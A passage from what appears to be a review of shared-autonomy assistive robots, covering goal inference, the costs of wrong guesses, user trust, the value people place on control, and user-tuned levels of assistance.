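Within 20 cm of the red cup, no push can get the hand away unless another object becomes the nearest. A user who starts pushing at 25 cm gets away, and the pull weakens as the hand moves farther from the cup. If she starts at 15 cm, the robot draws the hand to the cup even though she pushes in the right direction the whole time.

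The method for guessing the goal in Dragan and Srinivasa's own experiment avoided this problem. Participants steered the robot with their arms, and the software picked the object nearest to the position of the user's arm, a position the robot couldn't change. With a joystick, the software has to calculate the intended position from the robot's current position, which the software's help has already changed.

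Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy*, combine the user's command with the position of the hand:

confidence in an object = 0.3 × agreement + 0.7 × closeness

For a full-strength command, agreement ranges from −1, when the user pushes directly away from the object, to 1, when she pushes straight towards it. Closeness approaches 1 as the hand reaches the object. The team chose the weights in a small pilot study to make the robot helpful while still letting the user correct it.

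When the user lets go of the joystick, agreement is zero and the robot's confidence depends only on how close it is to an object. The robot then heads for the nearest object, and its confidence rises as it approaches. Letting go is a natural reaction when a robot does something odd, but under this formula it can cause more of the unwanted movement.

Software could break the loop by using only the user's commands as evidence, but people also steer differently when a robot helps them. In Dragan and Srinivasa's data, the software identified the right goal less of the time when the help was strong, apparently because participants moved less precisely.

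### Strong and cautious help

*Teleoperation with Intelligent and Customizable Interfaces* (Dragan, Srinivasa and Lee, 2013) describes an experiment in which eight students aged 18 to 28 guided a robot called HERB to one of two objects on a table, always the farther one. The experiment compared strong with cautious help on easy and hard tasks, both when the robot guessed the user's goal correctly and when it guessed wrong.

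The researchers made the robot guess right by telling it which object the student had to grasp. When it was meant to guess wrong, the robot aimed for the nearer object until the student's arm was closer to the target. Easy targets were within comfortable reach, and hard ones were at the edge of what the student could reach through the interface.

With cautious help, the robot assisted more as its confidence increased but never took over completely. It took over as soon as its confidence passed a threshold when giving strong help. Each student tried every combination once, which gave 64 attempts.

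An attempt took 28 seconds on average. Wrong guesses took 30.1 seconds longer than right ones, hard tasks took 22.9 seconds longer than easy ones, and strong help took 19.4 seconds longer than cautious help. All three differences were significant, but the last one depended on the guess:

| | Right guess | Wrong guess |
|---|---|---|
| Easy task | Similar times, preferences split evenly | Cautious help faster and generally preferred |
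| Hard task | Strong help faster for every student and generally preferred | Cautious help faster and generally preferred |

When the task was easy and the robot guessed the goal correctly, some students preferred cautious help even though it was slightly slower, because they felt more in control. Others, when given strong help, followed the robot's movement without realising that they were no longer steering.

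*Assistive Teleoperation*, a short paper that summarises these results, links users' desire for strong help to harder tasks. But even on hard tasks, students generally preferred cautious help when the robot headed for the wrong object.

The study is small, and its wrong guesses were unusually persistent. The researchers deliberately made them about as bad as they could while still letting the student correct them, so everyday errors may do less harm. The three-way interaction between difficulty, correctness and strength of help was not significant (p = 0.11), so the differences between the four cells are less certain than the overall effect of a wrong guess.

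### When a guess is worth acting on

Let B be the time that help saves when the guess is right, C the time it costs when the guess is wrong, and p the probability that the guess is right. On average, helping saves

p × B − (1 − p) × C

This is positive only if

p > C / (B + C)

Suppose a right guess saves 6 seconds and a wrong one loses 12, as in the example with the two cups. The robot then breaks even if it guesses right about 67% of the time (12/18). If it is right 75% of the time, it saves an average of 1.5 seconds per attempt (0.75 × 6 − 0.25 × 12).

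If a wrong guess frustrates the user so much that each lost second counts double, C becomes 24 and the break-even probability rises to 0.8. The same robot now leaves the user worse off by the equivalent of 1.5 seconds on average.

Dragan and Srinivasa calculated that strong help would be faster than cautious help if the robot were wrong in less than 16% of cases, so a wrong guess must have lost about five times as much time as a right one saved. Half of the guesses in the experiment were wrong, and strong help was 19.4 seconds slower on average. These figures imply that strong help saved about 9 seconds when the guess was right and added about 48 when it was wrong.

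Those figures average easy and hard tasks. On easy tasks, strong help saved almost no time even when the guess was right, so almost any risk of error would outweigh the gain in speed. Strong help saved more time on hard tasks, so the probability of a right guess needed to break even is lower there.

The right threshold also depends on the person. Students generally preferred the faster kind of help, but time accounted for only about 44% of the variation in their preferences (a correlation of 0.66). Some strongly preferred cautious help on hard tasks when the robot guessed wrong, even though they lost less time than others did, so a threshold that minimises average time would suit them badly.

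The calculation also assumes that p is how often the robot is right. Many confidence scores, including the one Belsare and colleagues use, aren't probabilities. Even a well-calculated probability can be too high if the user's goal isn't on the robot's list. Suppose the software gives the red cup 90% and the blue cup 10%, but there is a 30% chance that the user wants something else on the table. The true probability of the red cup is then 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, below the break-even point of 0.67.

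### Frustration and trust

Belsare and colleagues' 2025 study tested what happens when the user's goal is missing from the software's list of possible goals. The 18 participants, recruited on a university campus, used a joystick to grasp an object that stood behind and between two others. In one condition, the list included only the two objects in front, so every guess was wrong. In another, the software found objects with a camera on the robot's hand. Participants also used direct teleoperation. They rated each condition from 1 to 7 without knowing which one they had used.

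| Average rating | Direct teleoperation | Help with the target missing | Help with the camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frustration | 1.61 | 5.28 | 2.11 |
| Trust | 4.33 | 2.06 | 5.06 |
| Feeling of control | 5.78 | 4.06 | 4.67 |
| Interest in working with the robot again | 5.72 | 3.33 | 5.67 |

When the target was missing, the robot was significantly slower than under direct teleoperation. It pulled towards one wrong object and then the other while participants tried to steer between them. One participant said, "The robot is stuck in an infinite loop!" Nobody chose this condition as their favourite. About seven people preferred direct teleoperation, and a majority preferred help with the camera.

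The two kinds of help differed much more in trust and frustration than in the feeling of control. Users can evidently feel similarly in control of two robots but trust only one. A study that measures only the feeling of control could therefore miss much of the harm a wrong guess does.

This was an extreme test, because the robot never guessed right and the task was easy to do by hand. A milder error caused much less trouble in a shelving task, where the objects moved and the software's list of their positions became outdated. Participants still finished significantly faster than with direct teleoperation, and their average frustration was nearly the same (2.56 compared with 2.50).

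Average trust in the same software was 4.77 in the shelving task and 2.06 when the target was missing. Participants didn't know they were using the same software, so this doesn't show that trust recovers after errors. They had also practised correcting deliberate errors before the experiment, so new users without that practice might react worse.

Some users prefer to keep control even when the software guesses accurately. Three of the 18 participants preferred direct teleoperation in every task, including one in which the software knew all the possible goals. On average, they rated their trust in teleoperation at 6.0 and in the two kinds of help at 3.8 and 4.0. They also used the joystick more than average, so they may have come into conflict with the robot more often.

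Badly timed help can cause conflict even if the robot has the right goal. In *Affective Shared Autonomy*, participants watched recordings of their own work and labelled how they had felt. Negative states such as frustration and stress made up 13.4% of the labels without help and 9.0% with help that followed fixed rules. But with this help, negative states became slightly more common near the end of a task. Participants concentrated so much on the camera image that they overlooked messages about the help, which led to minor conflicts when the robot took over. The groups had only ten people each, and the comparison is descriptive.

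Research on forecasting suggests that people may judge a machine's errors especially harshly. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes were less willing to rely on it, even when it forecast better than a person. They lost confidence in a human forecaster more slowly. But *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people often gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. Both findings can be true if people start with a good opinion of algorithms and lose it when they see errors.

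We can't simply apply these results to assistive robots, because a user can correct a robot's movement halfway, unlike a forecast that has already failed. Kim and colleagues suggest that users tolerate their own poor performance better than a robot's, which is consistent with these results, but their groups were very small. The shared-control experiments also didn't vary when errors occurred, so they don't show whether an early error damages trust more than a late one.

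### Waiting until the robot is sure

The simplest way for the robot to avoid wrong guesses is to wait for more evidence. Suppose the two cups are equally likely at first, and each clear push towards one of them doubles its odds. Two pushes raise its probability to 0.8, which is enough if the break-even probability is 0.67. If the break-even probability is 0.8, the second push only reaches the break-even point, so the user has to push a third time.

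Meanwhile, the user has already done part of the work, so there is less time left to save. If B falls from 6 seconds to 3 and C stays at 12, the break-even probability rises from 0.67 to 0.8. If B falls to 1 second, it rises to 0.92. Waiting makes the robot surer of the goal but also raises the break-even probability, so on a short reach the robot may never be sure enough in time to help.

Waiting also doesn't help when the user's goal isn't among those the software considers. In Belsare and colleagues' task, the software always assigned high confidence to one of the wrong objects.

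### Helping where the likely goals agree

Help that suits every likely goal, such as moving forward when both cups are ahead, can start earlier and carries little risk, but it stops where the paths to the goals separate. If the final approach is the hard part of the task, the user gets help where she needs it least.

The same approach can help the robot decide how to grasp an object. Even if the robot finds the right cup, it can grasp it in a way that doesn't suit the user's task, which may be to drink from the cup or hand it to someone else. Bowman and colleagues criticise methods that consider only the most likely task, and their software accounts for uncertainty about the task when it plans a grasp. A grasp that works for both tasks avoids a serious mistake, although it may not be the best for either.

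The 2025 review *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* describes a bolder approach, in which the robot moves towards the most likely target but can switch if the user's commands point elsewhere. This saves more time when the guess is right, but the hand has to travel further back when it is wrong.

### Asking the user

The robot can also ask which object the user wants. If asking and answering takes A seconds and the robot then helps correctly, the user saves B − A. Asking is better than acting on a guess if

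A < (1 − p) × (B + C)

With B = 6, C = 12 and a question that takes 2 seconds, the robot should ask unless it is at least 89% sure. If the question takes 4 seconds, the robot should act on its guess once it is 78% sure. A question that takes 6 seconds or more uses up the whole saving.

Answering a robot's question takes longer for someone who has to select an object with a sip-and-puff switch, so a question that is sensible for one user may be useless to another. Questions also require the user's attention, even when they are quick to answer.

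A less disruptive option is to get clearer commands from the user. *Active Intent Disambiguation for Shared Control Robots* (2020) describes this as a "Help Me, Help You" exchange, in which the user's movements make her goal clearer and the robot can then help sooner and more accurately.

Dragan and colleagues trained four novices to exaggerate their movements to the left or right so that the software could infer their goals more easily. During training, the software displayed the goal it had inferred and its probability. The researchers scored each movement from −1, when the software confidently predicted the wrong goal, to 1, when it confidently predicted the right one. The average score rose only from 0.19 to 0.27, which may be too little to improve the robot's help noticeably.

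Four other people did the same training with a simulated robot whose arm moved like a human arm, and their score rose from 0.21 to 0.42. This suggests that the first group understood what to do but had trouble making HERB's arm do it. A user who can control only two directions at a time may have the same trouble, and the exaggerated path is also longer.

### Making errors cheap to correct

The robot can reasonably guess more often if the user can correct it quickly. If a wrong guess wastes 3 seconds instead of 12, and a right one still saves 6, the probability of being right that the robot needs to break even falls from 0.67 to 0.33. Quick recovery may also help explain why participants in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' feeding study were fairly tolerant of errors.

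A robot can limit the effects of a wrong guess by moving in a way that shows which goal it has inferred, so that the user notices the mistake sooner. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) describes software that balances progress towards the inferred goal against how clearly a movement reveals that goal. But if the guess is wrong, the clearer movement may take the robot's hand further from what the user wants before she responds.

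A limit on α makes it easier for the user to resist a wrong guess. In the red cup example, a limit just below 0.5 would let the user push the hand away from any distance. Belsare and colleagues set their limit at 0.8, and they think it helped participants overcome the robot's assistance when the target was missing. But a limit also weakens the assistance when the guess is right.

The robot can also give up control when the user resists. Dragan and Srinivasa found that students quickly moved against strong help when the robot headed for the wrong object. They suggest that software could detect this resistance by comparing the robot's plan with its actual movement. But a user may resist because she dislikes the route, as one participant in Javdani and colleagues' grasping experiment did. If the software treated this as evidence of a wrong goal, the robot might abandon the right one.

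Recognising frustration directly is still unreliable. The software in *Affective Shared Autonomy* used video of the face, heart signals and arm movements to distinguish seven states, including frustration, but it was right only 26% of the time. It started to help when it detected a negative state for one second, but it didn't stop just because the state had passed. If the help caused the frustration, such a system could prolong it.

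*Robot Trajectron V3* (2026) describes a robot that can move by itself to a position just before the grasp. The user then decides whether to grasp and completes the movement. The paper also reports a case in which the system guessed wrong and its help conflicted with the user's commands. The user can still correct the robot before it touches the object, so the consequences of a wrong guess are small. But she has to make the final movement herself even when the guess is right, and that may be the part she finds hardest.

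An undo button could move the robot's hand back along its path, but it can't put spilled water back in a cup. It may therefore be worth having the robot ask the user before a movement they can't reverse, even if asking is slow.

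## Is control wanted for itself or for what it brings?

Some people might want to steer even if the robot never guessed wrong. A few of Belsare and colleagues' participants, for example, preferred direct teleoperation in every task. At least five reasons could explain such a preference, and they lead to different predictions about whether people would want to control a robot that always finds the right object and never drops or spills anything.

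| Why the user keeps control | What she would do if the robot never failed |
|---|---|
| She values deciding as such | Keep some control, even if it costs time or effort |
| She distrusts the robot | Hand over once she has seen enough successes |
| The robot's objective leaves out something she cares about, such as the route or the pace | Keep control until the robot gets that right too |
| She enjoys the skill or the challenge | Steer where she enjoys it and hand over the chores |
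| She hasn't yet learned to use the help | Hand over after some practice, even if the robot stays the same |

Economists say that control has intrinsic value for someone who would give something up to have it even when it doesn't improve the result, and instrumental value for someone who wants it only because it leads to a better result. Wanting to decide for oneself is an intrinsic reason to keep control. Users have instrumental reasons when they distrust the robot or when its objective leaves out something they care about. Enjoyment of skill is harder to classify, because the user wants to do the activity and may not care who has the final say.

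Experiments with robots rarely show whether people want control for itself or for what it brings. In Collier and colleagues' experiment, participants felt less agency as help increased, even though the robot knew the goal. They may have disliked its route, or they may have missed steering. "Never failed" is also ambiguous. An engineer may count every bite that reaches the user's mouth as a success, even if she wanted the robot to wait until she had finished her sentence.

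### Betting on oneself

Economists have tried to measure the intrinsic value of control by how much money people give up for it. Overconfidence makes this difficult. Someone who wrongly thinks she will do better than her helper keeps control to get a better result, and an observer could mistake this for wanting control for itself.

In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) had participants pick one of two bets. One paid out if the participant got a quiz question right, and the other if a partner did. Separately, they asked participants how likely they thought each person was to succeed. To earn as much as possible given those beliefs, participants should have bet on themselves in 56.4% of the decisions, but they did so in 64.9%. On average, they were willing to give up 8% to 15% of their expected earnings from the bets.

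Participants bet on themselves 64.9% of the time. If they had wanted only money and judged their chances accurately, they would have done so half the time. Overconfidence explains 6.4 of the 14.9 percentage points of difference, and a preference for control accounts for the other 8.5.

Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012) describe the procedure in a working paper also called *The Control Premium*. Participants, mostly students, previewed each question for 15 seconds and estimated how likely they or their partner were to answer it correctly. They didn't yet know they would be betting. Then they made ten choices, each between $20 for a correct answer of their own and $20 for a correct answer by their partner. Each participant had a one-in-three chance of having one of these bets count.

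Suppose a participant gives herself a 50% chance and her partner 55%. Betting on herself costs her 5% of $20, or $1, in expected earnings. The average premium in the working paper was $0.62 or $1.19, depending on how it was calculated.

Participants answered all their own quiz questions no matter how they bet, so enjoying the quiz can't explain why they bet on themselves. They may still have enjoyed earning money through their own skill.

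People also differed in how they bet. Of the 84 participants whose individual choices the team analysed, 45 always took the bet they considered more likely to pay. Twenty-six gave up expected earnings at least once to bet on themselves, and 15 did so at least once to bet on their partner. When the two bets' chances of paying differed by more than 20 percentage points, almost everyone took the better bet. This suggests that people who give up earnings for control do so mainly when the expected loss is small.

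A participant may also avoid betting on her partner because she knows less about him than about herself. To test this, the team gave some participants more information, such as the partner's score on an earlier quiz. The average premium per person did not fall. But in the best-informed group, people bet on themselves in 59.7% of decisions, when their beliefs justified doing so in 59.3%. Owens and colleagues attribute this small gap to a few people who repeatedly bet on their partners. It is still somewhat unclear how much of the premium would remain if people knew their helper well.

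Participants who had their own estimates on the screen bet on themselves 59.9% of the time, compared with 64.9% in a group that never made estimates. People may be less willing to pay for control when they can see the cost.

### Turning down a better advisor

*The intrinsic value of choice* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot, 2017) used a computer algorithm as the helper, which is closer to a robot than a quiz partner is. Fifty people repeatedly chose between two coloured shapes. Choosing the right shape earned them £10 in half the trials and saved them from losing £10 in the other half. The right shape was random, so everyone was right 50% of the time.

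After 120 trials, participants could hand each choice to an algorithm whose success rate and fee they could see. Using an algorithm that was right 90% of the time and charged £2 was worth about £7 per trial, compared with £5 for guessing. At the end, each participant received a basic payment of £7 plus the average outcome of ten random trials.

The algorithm was the better choice in half the trials, but participants used it in only 29%. They kept the decision in nearly half of the trials where the algorithm would have done better, but handed it over in only 5% of the trials where the algorithm would have done worse. This cost them about £0.70 per trial on average.

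Participants slightly overestimated how often they picked the right shape, putting it at 57% when the true rate was 50%. But when the researchers judged the choices by each person's own estimate, participants still kept decisions they should have given away in 42% to 44% of the relevant trials. They gave away decisions they should have kept in only 8% to 9%.

The researchers also estimated how good an algorithm had to be before each person would use it half the time. After the correction for overconfidence, people were willing to give up £2.50 per trial to keep control over gains and £3.53 to keep control over losses.

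These amounts are less certain than the simple counts, especially for losses. The algorithms in the loss trials were worth between −£10 and £0, but the estimated switching points averaged −£0.82, with a standard deviation of £7.23. That spread is too wide for every point to fall within the tested range, so the statistical model must have placed some people's switching points outside it.

The correction for overconfidence may also be incomplete. Participants estimated their accuracy only once, at the end, but they saw each pair of shapes before deciding whether to delegate. Someone with a strong hunch about a particular pair might have kept that choice because she expected to be right. Owens and colleagues avoided this problem by asking about each question separately.

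The experiment doesn't fully rule out distrust either. Participants saw no results while using the algorithms, so they couldn't check the stated success rates. They may also have chosen the shapes themselves to have something to do, since delegating meant watching a message for about two seconds.

### The same gamble with and without the right to decide

*The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) uses a method in which nobody's skill affects the result. *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux, 2020) repeats the experiment in France and Japan and explains how the method works.

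A principal and an agent each choose one of two risky projects and buy a level of effort from 0 to 100, which is also the percentage chance of success. The principal then names the lowest level of effort from the agent at which she would let the agent's plan replace hers. In the ten rounds of the repeat experiment, the principal's own project paid her 180 to 560 points before the cost of effort if it succeeded, and 100 or 200 if it failed.

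Suppose the principal buys an effort of 50 for 25 points, which gives her an equal chance of ending up with 195 points or 75. She is willing to hand over control if the agent's effort is at least 40. An effort of exactly 40 would give her a 40% chance of 190 points and a 60% chance of 100, so her minimum implies that she finds the two arrangements equally good.

Later, the experimenters offer her the same two gambles as plain lotteries, without telling her where they come from, and ask for the smallest certain payment she would accept in place of each. If she asks for 140 points for her own gamble and 160 for the agent's, she values the agent's gamble 20 points more when neither involves a decision. She treated the two as equal when her own came with the right to decide, so that right must have been worth 20 points to her.

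The chance of success depends only on the effort a player pays for, not on skill, so the principal cannot overestimate her own ability. The lotteries also measure her dislike of risk, which could otherwise be mistaken for a wish for control. Bartling and colleagues found that Swiss participants valued control for itself, by an amount that Ferreira and colleagues call economically meaningful. Ferreira and colleagues also found a significant value in both France and Japan.

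They also replaced the human agent with a computer program in some sessions. People who wanted control in order to have power over someone else, or to avoid another person's interference, should have valued it less when facing a program. But the only significant motive they found was self-reliance, the wish to carry out one's own decision. This makes it more plausible that people would value control over a robot too, although an earlier experiment with a different design found that people want to be free from others' interference.

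An assistive robot is meant to do what its user wants, but the program always chose the project that paid the agent more and set its effort at random, so it was a poor model of an assistive robot in this respect.

### Leaving the schedule to a robot

People don't always try to keep control over decisions. In *Decision-making authority, team efficiency and human worker satisfaction in mixed human–robot teams*, Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues (2015) studied people who worked with a robot and another person. The teams fetched parts and built a Lego model, and someone had to decide who would do which job and when.

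Gombolay and colleagues found that the robot was better at scheduling, and that participants preferred to leave scheduling to it when this made the team more efficient. The researchers had expected that giving people part of the authority over scheduling would be best for both efficiency and satisfaction.

This result puts a limit on how much people value control, but it doesn't show that they place no value on it. Almost all of Owens and colleagues' participants took the better bet when it was much better, and a robot's schedule may be better by a similarly large margin. The participants in the Lego study also gave up the planning but still did their share of the building, whereas someone who delegated the choice of a shape had nothing left to do in that trial.

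Scheduling is also a chore for many people, and they may care little who does it as long as the work goes smoothly. The same people might object if the robot guided their hands while they put the bricks together.

### Autonomy, competence and relatedness

In self-determination theory, the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan give a broader account of why control matters. They propose that people have three basic psychological needs: to feel that their actions are their own and that they endorse them (autonomy), to feel able to do things well (competence), and to feel connected to other people (relatedness).

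A person can be autonomous in this sense without doing everything herself. She can be fully autonomous when she gladly tells a robot to bring her a drink, but may not be if she has to steer because the robot's help is so bad. The theory therefore explains why choosing to accept help can matter as much as the amount of help.

It also explains why control over the goal may not be enough. A user who chooses the cup but never steers the robot gets little chance to feel competent. Relatedness is another consideration, though joystick studies usually leave it out. Someone eating with friends may prefer an automatic robot because it lets her join the conversation.

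Some experiments support a link between the wish for control and this kind of autonomy. In *On the economic value of decision rights*, Meemann found that people who cared more about self-determination also valued decision rights more for their own sake. This intrinsic value varied with the size of the stakes, the risk, and whether people could gain or lose money.

In DeCaro, DeCaro and colleagues' *Procedural and economic utilities in consequentialist choice* (2020), participants who had a choice felt more self-determined and were more satisfied with their gains, but not with their losses. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues' participants, however, kept control just as often when they could lose money. People may want to make a decision even if doing so doesn't make them any happier with a bad result.

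The theory is much less useful for predicting which arrangement a particular user will choose. If she struggles with the joystick, direct teleoperation gives her control but may make her feel incompetent. Automatic help prevents those failures, but then she can't take credit for succeeding. The theory doesn't specify how much of one need a person would trade for another, so it can explain either choice after she has made it.

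### From shapes and schedules to a fork

The three delegation experiments make it likely that many people value control beyond the results they expect from it. They are weaker evidence of how much a disabled person would give up to control the robot that feeds her.

Keeping control in the experiments took almost no effort, only a click or a bet. A person who would pay 10% of her earnings to choose a shape might not spend an extra ten minutes steering a robot arm to make popcorn.

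Using money as the prize also rules out one of the five explanations, that the algorithm's objective leaves out something important about the prize, because £10 is the same whether a person or an algorithm wins it. A bite of food can arrive too early, at an awkward angle or with too much sauce, so users of a feeding robot have practical reasons for wanting control that the participants in these experiments didn't have. They may also fear that the fork will hurt them, which is a different kind of loss from losing £10.

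The participants also had many other decisions to make that day. Someone who depends on caregivers for dressing, washing and getting out of bed may care more about the few movements she can direct. Or she may be so used to help that one more automatic movement hardly matters to her. We can't learn from experiments with healthy volunteers which is more common.

*Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* cites research in which people were unwilling to use a superior forecasting algorithm unless they could have a small effect on its result. The paper attributes such behaviour to a preference for authorship. This result may apply fairly directly to assistive robots, because it concerns the form of control people want rather than how much they would give up for it. If users of these robots feel the same way, a small say in the movement might satisfy some of them, even if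 the robot does nearly all the work.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

An experiment with assistive robots would have to keep the robot's movement the same while changing who controls it. People with motor impairments could use a robot arm at home for several weeks to bring a cup to their mouth. They would always select the cup themselves, so the robot would never have to guess the goal.

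A user could steer the robot on some days, and on others the robot could repeat one of her own successful attempts, with the cup in the same place and at the same speed. If she liked the replay as much as steering, and preferred it to the robot's usual route, she probably wanted to steer because the robot's objective left out something she cared about in the movement. If she still wanted to steer despite the extra effort, she would probably value making the decisions or using her skill.

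The team could tell these two motives apart by offering a third arrangement, in which she picks one of several paths she has recorded and the robot follows it. This should satisfy someone who mainly wants to decide, but someone who enjoys the skill should still miss the joystick.

The team could then measure how much time she would give up to keep control. Suppose steering takes her 90 seconds, and she accepts the replay only when the robot speeds it up to take 60 seconds. She is then giving up 30 seconds, plus the effort of steering, to keep control. Before each choice, she would estimate how likely each method was to succeed, as Owens and colleagues' participants did. The team could use these estimates to separate the value she places on control from overconfidence in her steering and distrust of the robot.

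Distrust and lack of practice both fade with time, so the experiment would also need two groups of new users to tell them apart. One group would first watch the robot succeed many times without operating it, and the other would practise with it for the same number of attempts. If watching made people as willing to hand over control as practising did, distrust was probably the main obstacle. If only practising made them more willing, they had needed to learn how to work with the robot's help.

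The replay would need editing, because a recording of joystick control includes pauses for switching modes, which the user presumably never wanted. The team could cut the pauses and slow the rest of the movement to keep the total time the same.

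## What do people choose when they can set the amount of help?

In most experiments with assistive robots, the researchers decide how much the robot helps. People who can set the level themselves usually keep some help, but some reduce it even when this makes them slower. The evidence is limited and comes mainly from 17 people who adjusted how much a robot arm helped them in a laboratory and one man who used a feeding robot at home for five days.

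### What users can adjust

The most direct setting is a dial or slider for the assistance level α. Collier and colleagues' participants left such a dial near the middle in about half of their attempts. A robot can also offer a few named modes, such as low, medium and high help, or respond to requests for "more" and "less".

These settings change the amount of help for the whole task, but a user may want a lot of help with one part and none with another. Karim, Nanavati and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Levels of Autonomy for Personalization in Assistive Robotics*, interviewed a man with quadriplegia (paralysis that affects the arms and legs) about a feeding robot that has to centre its camera over his plate. They showed him simulated videos of three options: the user steered the arm all the way, the robot searched for the plate by itself, or the user steered until part of the plate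 was in view and the robot did the rest.

He most liked steering first and then handing over to the robot, and thought he would do this "99% of the time". He expected to get the arm near the plate quickly but to struggle with the fine positioning. If the robot took more than 30 seconds to take over, he would rather finish the task himself, so he suggested a button to start the robot's help. This is one person's opinion of some videos, but it shows the limits of a fixed setting. With α at 0.5 throughout, he would get help he doesn't need at the start and too little at the end.

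Other settings change how the robot moves without changing who steers. The user of an automatic feeding robot may be able to choose how fast the fork approaches and how far from her mouth it stops. This gives her some control over the motion even if she can't or doesn't want to steer.

Users can also adjust the controls themselves. Ranganeni, Ponto and Cakmak (2023) studied a customised interface for Stretch, a wheeled robot with an arm, in *Evaluating Customization of Remote Tele-operation Interfaces for Assistive Robots*. A later home trial slightly reduced the help Henry Evans needed from his caregivers, according to CREATE (2024), an accessibility research centre at the University of Washington. Better controls could make steering less tiring and so reduce how much help a user wants from the robot.

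### Three numbers and four requests

Gopinath and colleagues let people adjust the curve that links α to the robot's confidence in the inferred goal. It has three parameters:

- the start, which is the confidence at which help begins
- the plateau, which is the confidence at which help stops growing
- the maximum, which is the highest α the robot can reach

Between the start and the plateau, α rises in a straight line:

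α = maximum × (confidence − start) / (plateau − start)

Suppose help starts when the robot's confidence reaches 0.3 and levels off at 0.8, where α reaches its maximum of 0.7. At a confidence of 0.55, halfway between the two, α is half the maximum, or 0.35. Below 0.3 the user gets no help, and above 0.8 α stays at 0.7, so the user's own command always keeps at least 30% of the weight.

If each parameter can take 11 values from 0 to 1, and the start can't be higher than the plateau, there are 726 combinations, more than most users would want to search through. Participants asked for more or less help in ordinary words, and a researcher changed the parameters by fixed rules. A full step was 0.1, and a "little" step was 0.05. If someone asked for more help and then immediately for less, the researcher halved the step again to keep the setting from swinging back and forth.

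The table applies the published rules to the example.

| Request | Start | Plateau | Maximum | α at confidence 0.4 | α at 0.55 | α at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| "More" | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| "Little more" | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| "Little less" | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| "Less" | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

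When the robot's confidence is high, every request has the effect the user expects. But at a confidence of 0.4, "less" slightly increases the help because it also makes the help start sooner, while "little more" reduces it. Gopinath and colleagues changed several parameters at once to make the difference easier to notice. Participants tried each new setting, so they could ask for another change if it felt wrong. But someone who asks for less help may want it to start later, grow more slowly or stay weaker at the end, and the robot can't determine which from the word alone.

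### What 17 people chose

Thirteen participants had no injury and were 26 years old on average. The other four had spinal cord injuries in the neck and were 35 on average. Participants used a joystick to steer a Kinova MICO arm in two tasks. In one, they positioned the gripper to grasp a mug or a box, and in the other, they positioned a spoon to scoop from one of two bowls.

Before tuning the help for each task, participants tried direct teleoperation and three preset levels. Tuning took 10 minutes on average and never more than 15. Everyone reached a setting they were satisfied with. All the settings were within the range of the presets, so nobody turned the help off.

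Each of the 17 participants tuned the help twice, for 34 rounds in total. In seven rounds, they were slower on average with their own setting than with the highest preset, by at least one standard error. In 14 rounds, they switched modes more often. Gopinath and colleagues conclude that some people preferred keeping control to performing better.

These counts are weak evidence for that conclusion, because each average came from only about three attempts. If the two settings were equally fast, a gap that large in the same direction would occur by chance in roughly a fifth of the rounds, or about seven of 34. Chance alone could also produce more mode switches with the person's own setting in up to half of the rounds.

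The changes between the two tasks are better evidence. Participants began the second task with the setting they had chosen for the first and could then revise it. The uninjured participants reduced the help (p = 0.006), although they performed worse as a result. Those with spinal cord injuries increased it (p = 0.020), became faster and switched modes less. The order of the tasks varied, so a difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain these changes. The uninjured participants may have wanted more control, or may have grown more confident with the joystick and misjudged how much the help still improved their performance.

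People who find steering harder plausibly want more help, but four people are too few to establish this. Whether they used two or three joystick axes had no noticeable effect on how they changed the help.

Personal settings also narrowed the gap in completion time between the groups. Uninjured participants were significantly faster with direct teleoperation and with the lowest and highest presets, but not with personal settings (p = 0.096). A non-significant difference between 13 people and four doesn't show that the groups performed equally well, although Gopinath and colleagues treat their performance with personal settings as equivalent. The gap narrowed partly because the uninjured participants chose settings that slowed them down.

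Participants rated the usefulness of the help at 5.9 out of 7. They rated their own contribution to the task at 5.5 and the system's at 5.1. The questionnaire didn't include a comparison between their own setting and the presets, so we don't know whether tuning made them more satisfied.

### Should the robot adjust the help by itself?

A robot could also adjust the help without asking, which would save the user the ten minutes of tuning and let the robot respond when she gets tired or her condition changes. *An Approach for Online User Customization of Shared Autonomy* (Jain and Argall, 2016) instead proposes that users adjust the help themselves while using the device.

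Software that adjusts the help needs a measure of success. Software that minimised completion time would have restored the help that the uninjured participants had turned down. Gopinath and colleagues avoided this problem by not defining a measure and letting each user adjust the help until she was satisfied, whatever her reasons.

Help that adjusts itself can also be harder to predict, as it was at first for the operators in *Affective Shared Autonomy*. When the user sets the curve, the amount of help (α) still varies with the robot's confidence, but the curve stays the same until she changes it, so she has a better chance of learning it.

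The two approaches can be combined. Karim and colleagues suggest that a robot could save the steering movements a user repeats in a particular place and later carry them out automatically. The user would then hand over a movement she has already shown the robot, so the robot wouldn't need to work out what she wants.

### Meals outside the laboratory

Tuning a curve takes patience and doesn't help when the robot can't find the plate. In *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System* (2025), Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues tested whether users could deal with such problems if they had enough control. Six people with motor impairments used a robot arm to eat a meal of their choice in a cafeteria, an office or a conference room.

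Users controlled the robot through an app on their own phone or tablet. They tapped a piece of food in the camera image and chose one of three outlines that the software proposed. The robot then picked up the food and brought it to their mouth. They could pause it at any time, send it back or have it try again. The app also had a mode for direct teleoperation, but the team left this and most of the settings out of the first study.

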